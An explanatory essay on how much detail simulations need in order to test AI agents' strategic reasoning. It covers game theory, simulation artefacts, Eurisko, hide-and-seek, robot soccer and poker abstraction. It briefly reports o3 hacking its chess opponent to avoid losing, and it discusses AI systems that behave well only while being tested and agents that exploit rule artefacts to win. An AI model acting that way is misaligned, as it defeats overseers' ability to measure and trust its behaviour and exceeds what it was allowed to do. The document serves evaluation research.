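# How much detail simulated environments need to test AI agents' strategic behaviour

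## What a strategic simulation leaves out, and how reasoning differs from exploiting its rules

A strategic simulation is an artificial environment in which two or more players make choices and each player's result depends partly on what the others choose. Economists, political scientists and military planners have long used such environments to study or train people, and researchers now place AI agents in them too. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts step by step toward a goal instead of only answering a question. The environments range from games that fit in a table with four cells to full games of Civilization, a computer game in which players run rival empires over thousands of years, and simulated companies that an agent manages for a year.

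The usual aim of a strategic simulation is to test whether an agent can reason strategically, which means choosing actions based on what others want, know and are likely to do, and changing those actions when these things change. Every simulation leaves out most of the situation it represents and contains features that the situation lacks, such as a fixed last turn or a programming error. An agent can score well by exploiting these features, so a high score alone does not show that it can reason strategically.

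### Two shops, built twice

Suppose two grocers on one street sell the same box of fruit. Each buys it for 5 and charges either 10 or 8. Every day, a hundred customers each buy one box from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the shops if the prices are equal. If both grocers charge 10, each earns 50 × 5 = 250. If only one cuts to 8, that grocer earns 100 × 3 = 300 and the other earns nothing. If both cut, each earns 50 × 3 = 150. Each grocer earns more by cutting, whatever the other does (300 instead of 250, or 150 instead of nothing), but both earn less when both cut than when neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

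The two grocers, real or imagined, are the target situation, which is what researchers want to use the simulation to understand. A mechanic is a rule that turns players' actions into consequences in a simulation. This version has hardly any mechanics besides the rule that sends customers to the cheaper shop. It is an abstract environment, small enough to describe in full and, in this case, to solve with a short calculation by hand.

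A designer could also simulate the same street as a working business, with limited shelf space, a supplier who delivers two days late, fruit that rots and customers who remember being turned away. Detailed environments like this have many interacting mechanics and are usually too large to solve. Their payoffs emerge from the mechanics as the simulation runs, rather than being written down in advance.

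A single added mechanic can change the strategic problem. Suppose each shop can stock only a limited number of boxes a day and pays only for those it sells, and customers who find one shop sold out buy from the other, even at 10. These rules affect earnings only when one shop cuts its price and the other doesn't. If both charge the same price, each still earns 250 at the high price or 150 at the low one.

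| Boxes each shop can stock | Price-cutter earns | Shop that stays at 10 earns | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0 | Cutting, whatever the rival does |
| 90 | 270 | 50 | Cutting, whatever the rival does |
| 75 | 225 | 125 | Charging the same as the rival |
| 60 | 180 | 200 | Staying at 10, whatever the rival does |

A best response is the action or plan with the highest payoff, given how the other players behave. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. With room for 90 boxes, the only equilibrium is for both grocers to cut their prices. With room for 75, there are two equilibria in which each grocer settles on one price, with both prices high or both low. With room for 60, there is no longer a dilemma, because self-interest keeps both prices high. A researcher who considered only the four-cell table might see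 an agent keep its price at 10 in this last case and mistake its self-interest for restraint, or even collusion.

### Rules, story, actions and opponents

A simulation's level of abstraction is how much of a situation it represents with working rules, rather than leaving it out or only describing it in words. In *A Certain Level of Abstraction*, the games scholar Juul (2007) illustrates this distinction with *Cooking Mama*, a video game about preparing meals. The player can slice a cucumber, but only into one kind of slice. The tablecloth is only a picture, and the world outside the kitchen is missing, so the player can't order take-out instead of cooking.

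Juul sorts the elements of a game into fiction, rules, or both. A back story that no rule implements is fiction only, a player's several lives are a rule only if the story doesn't explain them, and a car that drives is both. In the grocers example, a sentence about their long friendship, added above the payoff table, is fiction only. If the simulated business shuts on day 30 and the story gives no reason, that is a rule only, and this kind of rule causes trouble later.

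People often conflate four things when they call a simulation "more realistic": its rules, its story, the available actions and the other players. A designer can add detail to any of these without adding it to the others.

A game's framing is the story and wording used to present it, which can change while the rules and payoffs stay the same. A researcher can add three pages about two families, their debts and an old feud to the four-cell table, and the rules stay just as simple. Chess, by contrast, has intricate rules, and its story about kings and bishops is, as Juul remarks, unlikely to help anyone play.

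The actions available to an agent limit what a test can reveal. Juul even equates a game's level of abstraction with the actions it gives the player. In *Diner Dash*, a game about running a restaurant, the chef is presumably cooking much as in *Cooking Mama*, but the player cannot do the cooking, which makes it a different game. Similarly, an agent playing a grocer with only two price buttons cannot write to its rival and propose a cartel, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have done so, however many rounds are run.

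A detailed simulation can still have simple opponents. If a rival shop follows a script, such as always copying yesterday's price, then even a simulated business with a hundred game mechanics poses a modest strategic problem, because the agent only has to work out the script. Other language models, copies of the agent, and people are harder, less predictable opponents.

The model interacts with the simulation through a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. If the harness leaves out last week's sales figures, an agent that fails to notice a price war may lack that information rather than the ability to reason.

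### Where a good score can come from

An agent that runs the detailed shop for thirty simulated days and finishes richer than every competitor could have done so in different ways. It may have responded to the strategic structure by noticing that the rival sold out by noon, keeping its own price high, and lowering it only after the rival had put in bigger shelves. It may have recalled a familiar solution, since language models are trained on many economics textbooks and game guides and can follow a well-known recipe without checking that it fits. Or it may have stopped buying stock in the last week and sold everything it had left, because the simulation ends on day 30 and counts only cash.

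That last trick relies on an artefact, a feature of the simulation that stands for nothing in the target situation. Behaviour that succeeds only because of an artefact is an exploit. The term has a narrower meaning among people who build simulations of societies. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) separates a model's core assumptions, which its makers think important, from accessory ones that only make the program run. It defines an artefact as a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption everyone took to be harmless, such as a finding that appears when space is a grid of squares and vanishes on a grid of hexagons. On this definition, an artefact stops being one as soon as somebody discovers it, and programming mistakes are classed separately as errors. The broader sense is more practical for testing agents, because an agent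 can exploit the fixed last day even if the designer knows about it.

An agent can exploit a simulation's rules through strategic reasoning. Suppose a supplier in a 30-day simulation delivers on credit and cuts off customers after three missed payments. An agent that stops paying three deliveries before the end has worked out what the supplier knows, when it will react, and that the reaction will come too late. The plan works only because the simulation ends on day 30. Eurisko, a program that won a 1981 wargame tournament with fleets no human player had thought sensible, is a famous early case of a machine finding such exploits by search.

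Exploits can also arise without reasoning. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) recounts an older experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves and evolved. The experimenters wanted to keep replication rates low and checked those rates in particular episodes. Without any planning, the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes. The paper argues that, for testing, it is enough that a system behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, whatever goes on inside. That also seems right for the definition of strategic reasoning above, which concerns how choices vary with what others want and know and takes no view on consciousness or "true" understanding.

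Whether a behaviour is an exploit depends on the situation the simulation represents. If it represents a grocer who expects to trade for years, not paying a supplier on the last day is an exploit and doesn't help predict what such grocers do. If the grocer's lease really ends that day and he is about to move abroad, the same conduct is an unpleasant but fair forecast. Kovařík and colleagues mention that o3, a model from OpenAI, hacked its opponent at chess to avoid losing. That game is useless as a measure of chess skill, but the hack is exactly what matters to someone studying what an agent with access to a computer does when it is about to lose. A designer therefore cannot say which behaviour is cheating without first specifying what the simulation represents. Galán and colleagues similarly point out that a program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 contains no error if its programmer intended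 it to do so.

### Four tests

A single run rarely settles where a score came from. Researchers learn more by altering one thing and running the simulation again.

Researchers can test whether an agent is reasoning by changing a rule that matters. Cutting the shelves from 90 boxes to 60 should make an agent that reasons about the street stop undercutting, while an agent that has merely learned "in a price war, cut first" will continue. Researchers can test a suspected exploit the same way, by letting the business run to day 60 or hiding the closing date, and checking whether the agent keeps its lead. These tests require a prediction of what should change. Anyone can calculate that for a four-cell table, but often nobody can for a business with a hundred interacting mechanics, so the researcher has to guess the direction of the change. This is probably the biggest drawback of detail.

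An agent that reasons about a game's rules and payoffs should behave the same way when only the wording changes. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) took a step towards testing this by calling the two actions blue and yellow and never naming the prisoner's dilemma in the prompt. But the prompt still listed the payoffs (3 each for two blues, 1 each for two yellows, 4 for a lone yellow, 0 for a lone blue), and a model that knows the game can recognise it from the order of those numbers. The prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which is hardly neutral framing.

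**Changing the opponent** tests whether an agent is reasoning about its rivals. On the street without stock limits, the best response to a grocer who always charges 10 is to cut the price every day and collect 300 a day. Against a grocer who copies yesterday's price, steady cutting brings 300 once and 150 a day from then on, whereas holding at 10 brings 250 a day. An agent that has seen enough of both rivals to tell them apart, but still treats them alike, is not reasoning about them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* included a similar variation. Some agents met the same opponent in every round, while others knew that their opponents would change and received no history of any particular one. Cheating is safer when opponents change, because the cheated player may never get a chance to retaliate.

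Researchers can move the agent to a new game with the same structure. The grocers can become two farmers who draw on one well, and the numbers can change too. Multiplying the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 by seven and adding two gives 37, 23, 9 and 2, which don't resemble a textbook example but pose the same problem to a player who wants as many points as possible. Researchers then measure transfer, the extent to which behaviour or rank in one environment predicts behaviour or rank in another. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, since an agent may do badly in a new game because it has misunderstood the rules. Juul observes that newcomers to *Age of Empires II* can guess what knights, catapults and fields are for, while *StarCraft*, a game of the same type set among aliens, gives them few clues. A familiar story helps players learn the rules, so removing it makes the game harder to learn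 as well as harder to recall.

All four tests rely on the agent treating the simulation roughly as it would treat the real thing. An agent may not do so if it has simulation awareness, a stated or inferred belief that its surroundings are simulated.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma in numbers

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that researchers use most often, two players who both cooperate get 3 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting. Repetition changes this because a player can make its cooperation in later rounds depend on whether the other player cooperated in earlier ones.

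Take the harshest threat available: "I cooperate until you defect once, and from then on I defect for ever." After each round there is a chance δ that another follows. A player who faces this threat and always cooperates can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now, and in every later round, can expect

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. The numerator is what a player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from defecting and the payoff under punishment. For the two grocers without stock limits, the same formula gives (300 − 250) / (300 − 150), or one third.

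At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14, so the threat of permanent defection works easily. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 points and defection 5.25, so the threat fails. No milder threat can succeed where permanent defection fails, so a player who cares only about its own points should then defect from the start.

The prediction at 0.2 is stronger than the one at 0.9. At 0.2, defection is the only sound choice for such a player. At 0.9, constant cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is constant defection, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. An agent that defects at 0.9 may therefore not be making a mistake, since it might expect its partner to defect. If the agent knows that its partner is using the threat, both predictions are definite, and it should cooperate at 0.9 and defect at 0.2.

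If both players know the game lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten, because no later round remains in which cooperation could be rewarded. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine earns no reward either, and both defect there too. The same reasoning extends back to round one, so two players who follow it earn 10 points each, instead of the 30 they would earn by always cooperating. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to be certain that the other reasons the same way at every step. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for 32 points. David Kreps and three fellow economists showed in 1982 that even a small doubt about what kind of player the other is can make cooperation rational until late in such a game.

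Defecting in round ten is correct play under either assumption about the partner, but it may still be an artefact of the simulation's fixed last round. If the simulation is meant to represent two grocers with no closing date in view, the real situation has no last round, and the agent's defection shows only how it handles endings. A simulation of a building contract with a completion date should include a last round, and defection there is part of the behaviour being tested.

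What an agent knows about when a game will end matters as much as when it actually ends. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models play with these same payoffs and judged their cooperation against the backward-induction standard for a game of known length. The second version withdrew that comparison because nobody had told the models how long the game would last. The models had cooperated at rates between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15, which would be a departure from equilibrium if they had known the game's length. Since they didn't know it, the same cooperation can be equilibrium play, provided they thought the game likely enough to continue.

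Several groups have varied the chance of another round, with inconsistent results. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the chance that the game would end after any given round from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. After the other player had cheated it, Google's Gemini returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time at the 10% setting and 1.7% at 25%. At 75%, it always defected. OpenAI's model shifted in the opposite direction and always cooperated at 75%. Gemini's shift is the one game theory recommends, but this is standard textbook material, so a model could produce the shift from memory. The behaviour of OpenAI's model suggests neither reasoning from the theory nor recalling it. It may reflect a trained habit of being agreeable, though that is only a guess.

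*CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation under plain repetition hardly responded to the chance of another round. A flat response counts against an agent only if the chances tested lie on both sides of the threshold, and with the payoffs above, theory also predicts no change between 0.6 and 0.9. *CoopEval* also found that players who could see a record of their partner's past conduct cooperated more effectively when future rounds were less likely. This is harder to excuse, because the incentives suggest the opposite. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) has a cleaner design for studying endings. It compared sessions that ended at random with sessions of known, fixed length, for both people and models.

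### Start simple, or start descriptive

People who simulate societies have long disagreed about how much detail to start with. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist known for his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the best-known advocate of simplicity. In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, Axelrod (2005) adopts the army slogan "keep it simple, stupid" because researchers and their readers can only hold so much in mind. A surprising result is easier to interpret when they understand everything that went into the model, and other people can replicate a simple model and build on it. One of Axelrod's own models gave such an odd result that he spent several weeks finding out whether it was a real consequence or a bug. His main example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, in which families move only if more than a third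 of their immediate neighbours are of a different type. Sharply segregated districts form even though every family is fairly tolerant, and the model is small enough that researchers can trace why.

Axelrod allows exceptions. He thinks accuracy matters and simplicity does not when the goal is to forecast interest rates three months ahead, train a supertanker's crew or work out tactics for a new fighter aircraft.

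Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss gave the contrary advice in 2005, to "keep it descriptive, stupid". Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues (2019) explain in *Different Modelling Purposes* that the modeller includes by default every aspect of the situation for which there is evidence, and only then tries removing parts to see whether the behaviour changes. The best argument for this is that nobody knows beforehand which details matter. Weather forecasters can use well-tested physics to decide which processes to ignore, but students of social life have no such guide, and a process that nobody thought to include could overturn their result. The shelves in the grocers' shops are a small example, because someone who starts from the four-cell table has no particular reason to consider shelf space.

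Edmonds (2023), in *The inevitable "layering" of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, questions the assumption that we can find a model that is both simple enough to understand and good enough to be informative. Some phenomena may require models that their makers do not fully understand. In ecology, Evans, Grimm and colleagues (2013) likewise dispute the idea that general insight has to come from simple models.

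The argument for simple simulations is stronger when the thing being tested is an AI agent. The simulated families in Schelling's model just follow the rule he gave them, but an agent that is trying to win will look for loopholes, and each added mechanic may create another one that the researcher has to check for. Bad assumptions are also quick to spot in a small model. Kovařík and colleagues work through an example in which a company tests a possibly malicious coding assistant 1,000 times. If a malicious assistant misbehaves with a fixed chance of 1% per task, a clean record cuts the odds of malice from even to less than 1 in 20,000. Written out this way, the calculation clearly depends on that fixed chance, when the worry was that the assistant might behave well only during the test.

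Edmonds and colleagues judge how much detail a model needs by its purpose. They rate simplicity as important for exploring a theory or illustrating an idea, and descriptive detail as important for explaining or describing particular cases. They rate both as only helpful for prediction. They insist that a model's success at one purpose does not show that it suits another. For example, a payoff table can illustrate clearly how threats sustain cooperation without predicting what an agent will do when it runs a shop.

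They also describe how researchers can use both kinds of model, by building the descriptive one first and then approximating it with simpler ones that they can analyse. For the grocers, this would mean running the agent in the full business, then in the payoff table, and comparing how it sets prices in each. If its pricing differs, researchers would add the shelves to the table, then the late deliveries, then the customers' memories, and note which addition makes the agent behave as it did in the full business.

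## Earlier programs that exploited the rules of their simulation

None of the programs in this section is a language model, so none could win by recalling a textbook or a game guide. Their strategies came from the rules of a simulation, and each can usually be traced to a particular rule.

### Eurisko's fleets

In Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament version of the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller, each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Players then use dice and tables to resolve battles between the fleets. In June 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, set his program Eurisko to design a fleet under several hundred rules, according to an abstract that the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions* reproduces. Eurisko compared its designs by making them fight each other. Its fleet won the national tournament that July,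 over six knockout rounds. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*, a hobbyist page with an extract from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, includes Lenat's remark that nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played.

*The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted by collins355, lists 96 ships, 75 of which are copies of one armoured missile ship with a small planetoid for a hull. Players in a forum discussion with Spinward Flow disagree about whether these ships were there mainly to absorb enemy fire or also did most of the damage.

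The best evidence on why such a fleet could win is Doug Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), a draft of rule changes from that February. Housman, who ran tournaments of the game, doesn't mention Eurisko. He writes that "rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won in 1981, when many people had expected sleek, wedge-shaped battleships to win, and he lists the rules responsible. Missiles cost nothing and weighed nothing. A one-ton turret fired three a turn and never ran out, and some games ran for more than 400 turns. At 50 kilograms a missile, the weight in a newer edition of the rules, a turret firing for 400 turns would have launched 60 tonnes of ammunition. The huge guns that run the length of a battleship lost strength so fast under fire that they weren't worth their price. Designers also bought single batteries of weapons they didn't plan to use, because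 a lone battery weakened gradually under fire, while a ship with several batteries lost a whole battery with each hit. Some ships were statistically impossible to hit.

Housman proposed giving each launcher ten missiles, with extra missiles taking up space in a magazine. He also wanted an extra dice roll that would make every ship vulnerable, an end to the battery trick, and permission for players to abandon damaged ships. He had tried these changes in consolation rounds and was waiting for them to be officially adopted. The surviving copy of his proposal comes from a directory under Lenat's initials, so Lenat probably knew months ahead which loopholes an organiser wanted to close.

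It is less clear which rules applied at the national tournament of 1982. Pete, a player who has tried to reconstruct both events, found that accounts disagree, and Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) warns that the whole story is becoming legend. In the usual account, which goes back to Lenat, the organisers made a fleet's agility count for more. A fleet was only as agile as its slowest ship, so Eurisko blew up its own ships once damage had slowed them, and it won again. One player in the discussion with Spinward Flow understood that fast ships without armour had replaced the armoured rocks.

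In his 1983 account, Lenat said he read the results of Eurisko's overnight runs each morning, threw out bad ideas and steered the program towards promising ones. He credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won without the other. The fleets are therefore evidence of what a search through the rules can find when a clever person supervises it, but much weaker evidence of what the program could do unaided.

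Whether this was strategy or exploitation depends on the target situation. If the target is the tournament itself, nothing in the rules was an artefact, and Lenat and Eurisko understood them better than their rivals did. If the target is a war between fleets that have to carry their ammunition, the weightless missiles are an artefact and much of the 1981 design is an exploit. Losses in one tournament battle also did not carry over to the next. In a long campaign, a fleet that could barely manoeuvre or that sank its own damaged ships would have to face the next enemy with whatever remained, so a very different design would probably do best.

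The 1981 win is also weak evidence of strategic reasoning, because the fleet's design was fixed before Lenat knew whom he would face. The design worked well against the fleets Eurisko had simulated and happened to work well against the ones people brought. The second win is stronger evidence, since a program that had merely been lucky with its first design would have used it again after the rules changed. But the skill that carried over between the two years was finding loopholes in the rules.

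The detail in the rules helped to create those loopholes. The rules gave weights to turrets, armour, fuel and engines but not to missiles, which favoured missiles in every design. In a simpler game where nothing had a weight, the same omission would have given missiles no advantage.

### Hide-and-seek

Eurisko's opponents faced its fleet once, whereas the agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game played each other hundreds of millions of times, enough for one side to find an exploit and the other to find a defence against it.

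In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek by trial and error. The game ran in a physics engine, software that calculates how objects move and collide. Each arena held randomly placed walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders gained a point for each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost a point for each moment when any of them was visible. The seekers scored the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

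| Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the forts and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes |
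| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge, but seekers then learned to surf on boxes. A seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grip it and move, carrying the box along. This worked because the command to move applied a force to the agent's body even when the agent was not touching the ground, as if someone standing in a cart could make it roll by pulling on the sides.

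Surfing is an exploit if the simulation is meant to resemble the physical world. The hiders' response is harder to classify. Locking every box first was excellent play against the seekers they faced, but it would be wasted effort in a world where agents can't ride boxes. An artefact can therefore distort the behaviour of agents that never exploit it, because they have to defend themselves against one that does. A researcher who looked only at the hiders would see careful planning and might not notice that it was a defence against something impossible in the physical world.

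Packt Hub, relaying OpenAI's list, describes other exploits in which hiders used flaws in the contact physics to get rid of ramps, and seekers launched themselves upward by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally took a box and ran endlessly with it.

In one variant of the game, the hiders found an unexpected strategy that depended entirely on a rule, not on a flaw in the physics. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets around an arena and had the hiders protect them from the seekers, expecting the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the opening phase, when the rules freeze the seekers so that the hiders can prepare, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while a third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a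 box.

The researchers then tested whether hide-and-seek training helped the agents with other tasks. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks with the same objects and controls, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had previously been rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at keeping count of boxes that had passed out of sight. On building a shelter around an object, they learned more slowly than the agents that started from scratch and reached the same final performance.

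That last result is surprising because the agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, a blog post on the experiment, attributes it to skills that were too closely tied to their original setting for the agents to reuse after a little further training. Agents from the first stage of training, before any had used a tool, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages, which also suggests that the agents had mostly learned to build in that game rather than in general. Memory for places did improve with training, by about 20% between the first and last stages on the task of returning to the start.

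Variety in the arenas helped the agents learn. With random walls they went through all six stages, even when every team had one member and every game had the same seven boxes. Without walls they went through at most four, and only two in the most uniform version. But the rule about forces was the same in every game, and the seekers eventually found it.

### Making irrelevant detail unreliable

Two decades earlier, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) had set out a method for deciding what to vary. Jakobi, a roboticist at the University of Sussex, wanted to evolve control programs for robots, which means testing many candidates, keeping the best, altering them slightly and testing again. This is slow on a physical robot, and one earlier project had needed 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance in a small robot. A simulation is faster, but the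 evolved program may rely on something that is true only in the simulation and then fail on the robot.

The usual remedy was to model everything that might affect the robot as accurately as possible. Jakobi thought this hopeless, since no simulation copies the whole world, and proposed a "minimal simulation" instead. The designer starts with a behaviour and identifies which interactions between the robot and its surroundings are enough to produce it. For a robot that avoids obstacles, these might be how its sensors respond to nearby objects and how its wheels respond to the motors. The simulation has to model only this "base set" carefully.

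The designer has to make up values for everything outside the base set. Suppose a sensor pointed in some direction is known to return a number between 0 and 13, but nobody knows how often it returns each number. The simulation must still return something, perhaps always 7, perhaps any number in the range with equal chance. Either choice is an artefact that a control program could come to rely on. The designer therefore identifies as many of these made-up features as possible and changes them at random from one trial to the next. Each control program is scored on its average over several trials, so one that relies on a made-up feature does badly in some trials and loses to programs that rely only on the base set. The designer also varies the base set slightly, because it is never perfectly accurate, and this favours programs that can tolerate small errors.

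Jakobi tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to remember something and on a robot hung from a gantry that had to steer towards a triangle and ignore a square. The simulations were crude enough to run from look-up tables, and programs that did reliably well in them also worked on the robots. He warned that the hard part is spotting the made-up features, because many of them are accidents of programming. The rule about forces in hide-and-seek was one of these accidents.

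Designers of tests for AI agents can borrow the method. In the 30-day shop, they can pick a random closing date for each run, so that a habit of emptying the shelves on day 29 no longer helps. But Jakobi's control programs were simple, and a more capable agent that is told on the first morning that the run ends on day 43 can plan around that date. Random variation protects a test against such an agent only if the agent can't find out the value in time to use it.

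A crude simulation can be useful for training robots, but the results depend heavily on what is varied in it. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained pairs of simulated robots to play soccer together, then ran the resulting programs on two physical NAO robots, which are knee-high humanoids with cameras. Their simulator represented each robot as a rectangle, ignored gait and momentum, let robots pass through each other, and ran 30 times as fast as a detailed alternative. Existing software from the RoboCup team B-Human handled vision and walking, so the agents only had to learn where to go and when to kick.

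The pair had to score on an empty field and then on a field with a motionless defender, from three starting positions on each. The table gives the number of goals the physical robots scored in 30 attempts on each field.

| Simulator used for training | Empty field | With defender |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 27 | 23 |
| Simulated robots walk at the wrong speed | 20 | 17 |
| Simulated robots have their true size | 10 | 21 |
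| No randomness when a robot pushes the ball | 13 | 4 |

Removing the randomness did the most damage overall. Without it, a pushed ball always rolled the same way in the simulator, so the agents learned to push the ball to the goal and hardly kicked. On a physical field, a pushed ball drifts off course. Randomness made pushing unreliable in training, as Jakobi would have recommended, so kicking became the better strategy.

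In the third row, the full version of the simulator made each robot about four times its true size, halved the goal and let robots kick instantly, although a NAO takes about a second. All three changes helped, even though they made the simulator less realistic. When the researchers restored the true kicking time and tested the resulting agents in a detailed simulator, success from one starting position fell from 97% to 11%, because the delay had made kicking so hard to learn that the agents went back to pushing. Adding random errors to what the robots saw also made results worse from every starting position, so randomness doesn't always help.

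Labiosa and Hanna chose their adjustments by hand for this one task, and the only opponent was a robot that stood still. Their findings also concern training, where oversized robots and a small goal helped by forcing beginners to learn spacing and precision. A language model that is already trained when it is tested gets no such benefit, so the case for deliberately unrealistic rules is much weaker for testing than for training. The case for randomising whatever the designer had to invent applies to both.

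### Poker: solving a small game to play a large one

In robot soccer, a less realistic simulation could produce better players. Poker researchers found that a more faithful model could produce worse players, and they could measure the effect exactly.

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^18 possible states. In 2009 the best programs could solve games with about 10^12, so researchers shrank the game by treating similar hands as identical and removing some of the available bets. A solver then computed an equilibrium of the small game. To play the full game, the program had to translate its cards and bets into those of the small one. If an opponent bet five chips into a pot of four and the small game had only a bet the size of the pot, the program treated the bet as four chips. These small errors add up, and the program's estimate of the pot moves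 further from its actual size.

The measure of success is exploitability, which is how much more an opponent who knows a strategy perfectly can win against it than they would if both sides played an equilibrium of the full game. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, and higher values are worse. This sense of the term is unrelated to exploiting an artefact.

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested the widely held assumption that a larger and more faithful simplified game would give a less exploitable strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks, in which each player holds one card and a shared card is revealed halfway through. The game is small enough to solve, so they could calculate the exploitability of any strategy. In the simplified games in the table below, players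 know only whether the shared card pairs their own. Exploitability is in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| What the player can tell apart | What the modelled opponent can tell apart | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 0 |
| Jack, queen and king | Everything | 55.2 |
| Nothing about their own card | Everything | 219.3 |
| King from the other two | King from the other two | 272.2 |
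| Jack, queen and king | Jack, queen and king | 359.9 |
| Everything | Jack, queen and king | 491.0 |
| Nothing about their own card | Nothing about their own card | 755.8 |

Adding detail to the game can make the resulting strategy either more or less exploitable. Letting both players tell jacks from queens raised exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. Small games often have several equilibria, but even the least exploitable one in the finer game had an exploitability of 357.7, so the solver's choice of equilibrium explains little of the increase. Adding bet sizes also had mixed effects. When players could bet only all their chips, exploitability was 238.0. It rose to 373.3 when both players could also bet the size of the pot, then fell to 94.0 with four bet sizes.

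Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a small matrix game. Each number is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a simplified version of the game leaves the row player only B and the opponent only c. The row player chooses B, which wins at least 5 in the full game whatever the opponent does. If we add A to the simplified version, the solver switches to A, because A wins 8 against c and B wins 5. The switch takes advantage of an opponent who is missing the move d. In the full game, the opponent answers A with d and the row player wins nothing.

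Giving the opponent more moves can also worsen the row player's result in the full game. If the opponent has only a and b, any mixture that plays B at least five-eighths of the time is an equilibrium strategy for the row player, and each of these mixtures wins at least 3.75 on average in the full game. Adding c makes the row player shift to playing B six times in eleven, which guards against b and c but wins only about 3.3 against d.

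Giving the player more detail can never make the strategy more exploitable if the modelled opponent keeps every card and every move of the full game. The first three rows of the poker table follow this rule. In the table, even a player who can't see their own card until the shared card appears is less exploitable than a player who sees everything, if the first prepared for a complete opponent and the second for a simplified one. But a game with a complete opponent is usually too large to solve.

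Poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Outside such games, simplification causes another problem because players may also need to coordinate. *Selecting Robust Strategies Based on Abstracted Game Models* (Veliz and Kiekintveld, 2015) gives an example in which two players reduce the same four-action game to two actions in different ways. Each reduced game has a single, obvious equilibrium. When the players use those solutions in the original game, they each score −10, the worst possible result.

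In *Evaluating the Robustness of Game Theoretic Solutions When Using Abstraction*, Veliz (2016) tested which ways of choosing a strategy still work when a game is simplified. The tournaments had 18 agents playing more than 300 games at four levels of simplification, from 20 actions down to three. Some agents played an equilibrium of the simplified game, some guarded against the worst case, and others used models of how people with limited foresight choose. Equilibrium play did very well in zero-sum games, where agents using it had little reason to switch, but it was mediocre in other games. In a tournament on games that weren't zero-sum, keeping the five actions with the best average results worked better than merging similar actions into five groups, however the agents chose their strategies. Veliz and Kiekintveld suggest this is partly because players who both keep the best actions end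 up with the same simplified game, which makes methods that aim for the best joint result work much better.

These results don't show that a small game is a poor place to test an AI agent. A poker program takes a strategy from the small game and plays it in the large one, whereas a tester watches how an agent plays in the small game itself. A language model's play may also be far from the equilibrium that a solver would compute. The results don't favour simplicity in general either, since the crudest version of Leduc hold'em in the table gave the worst strategy.

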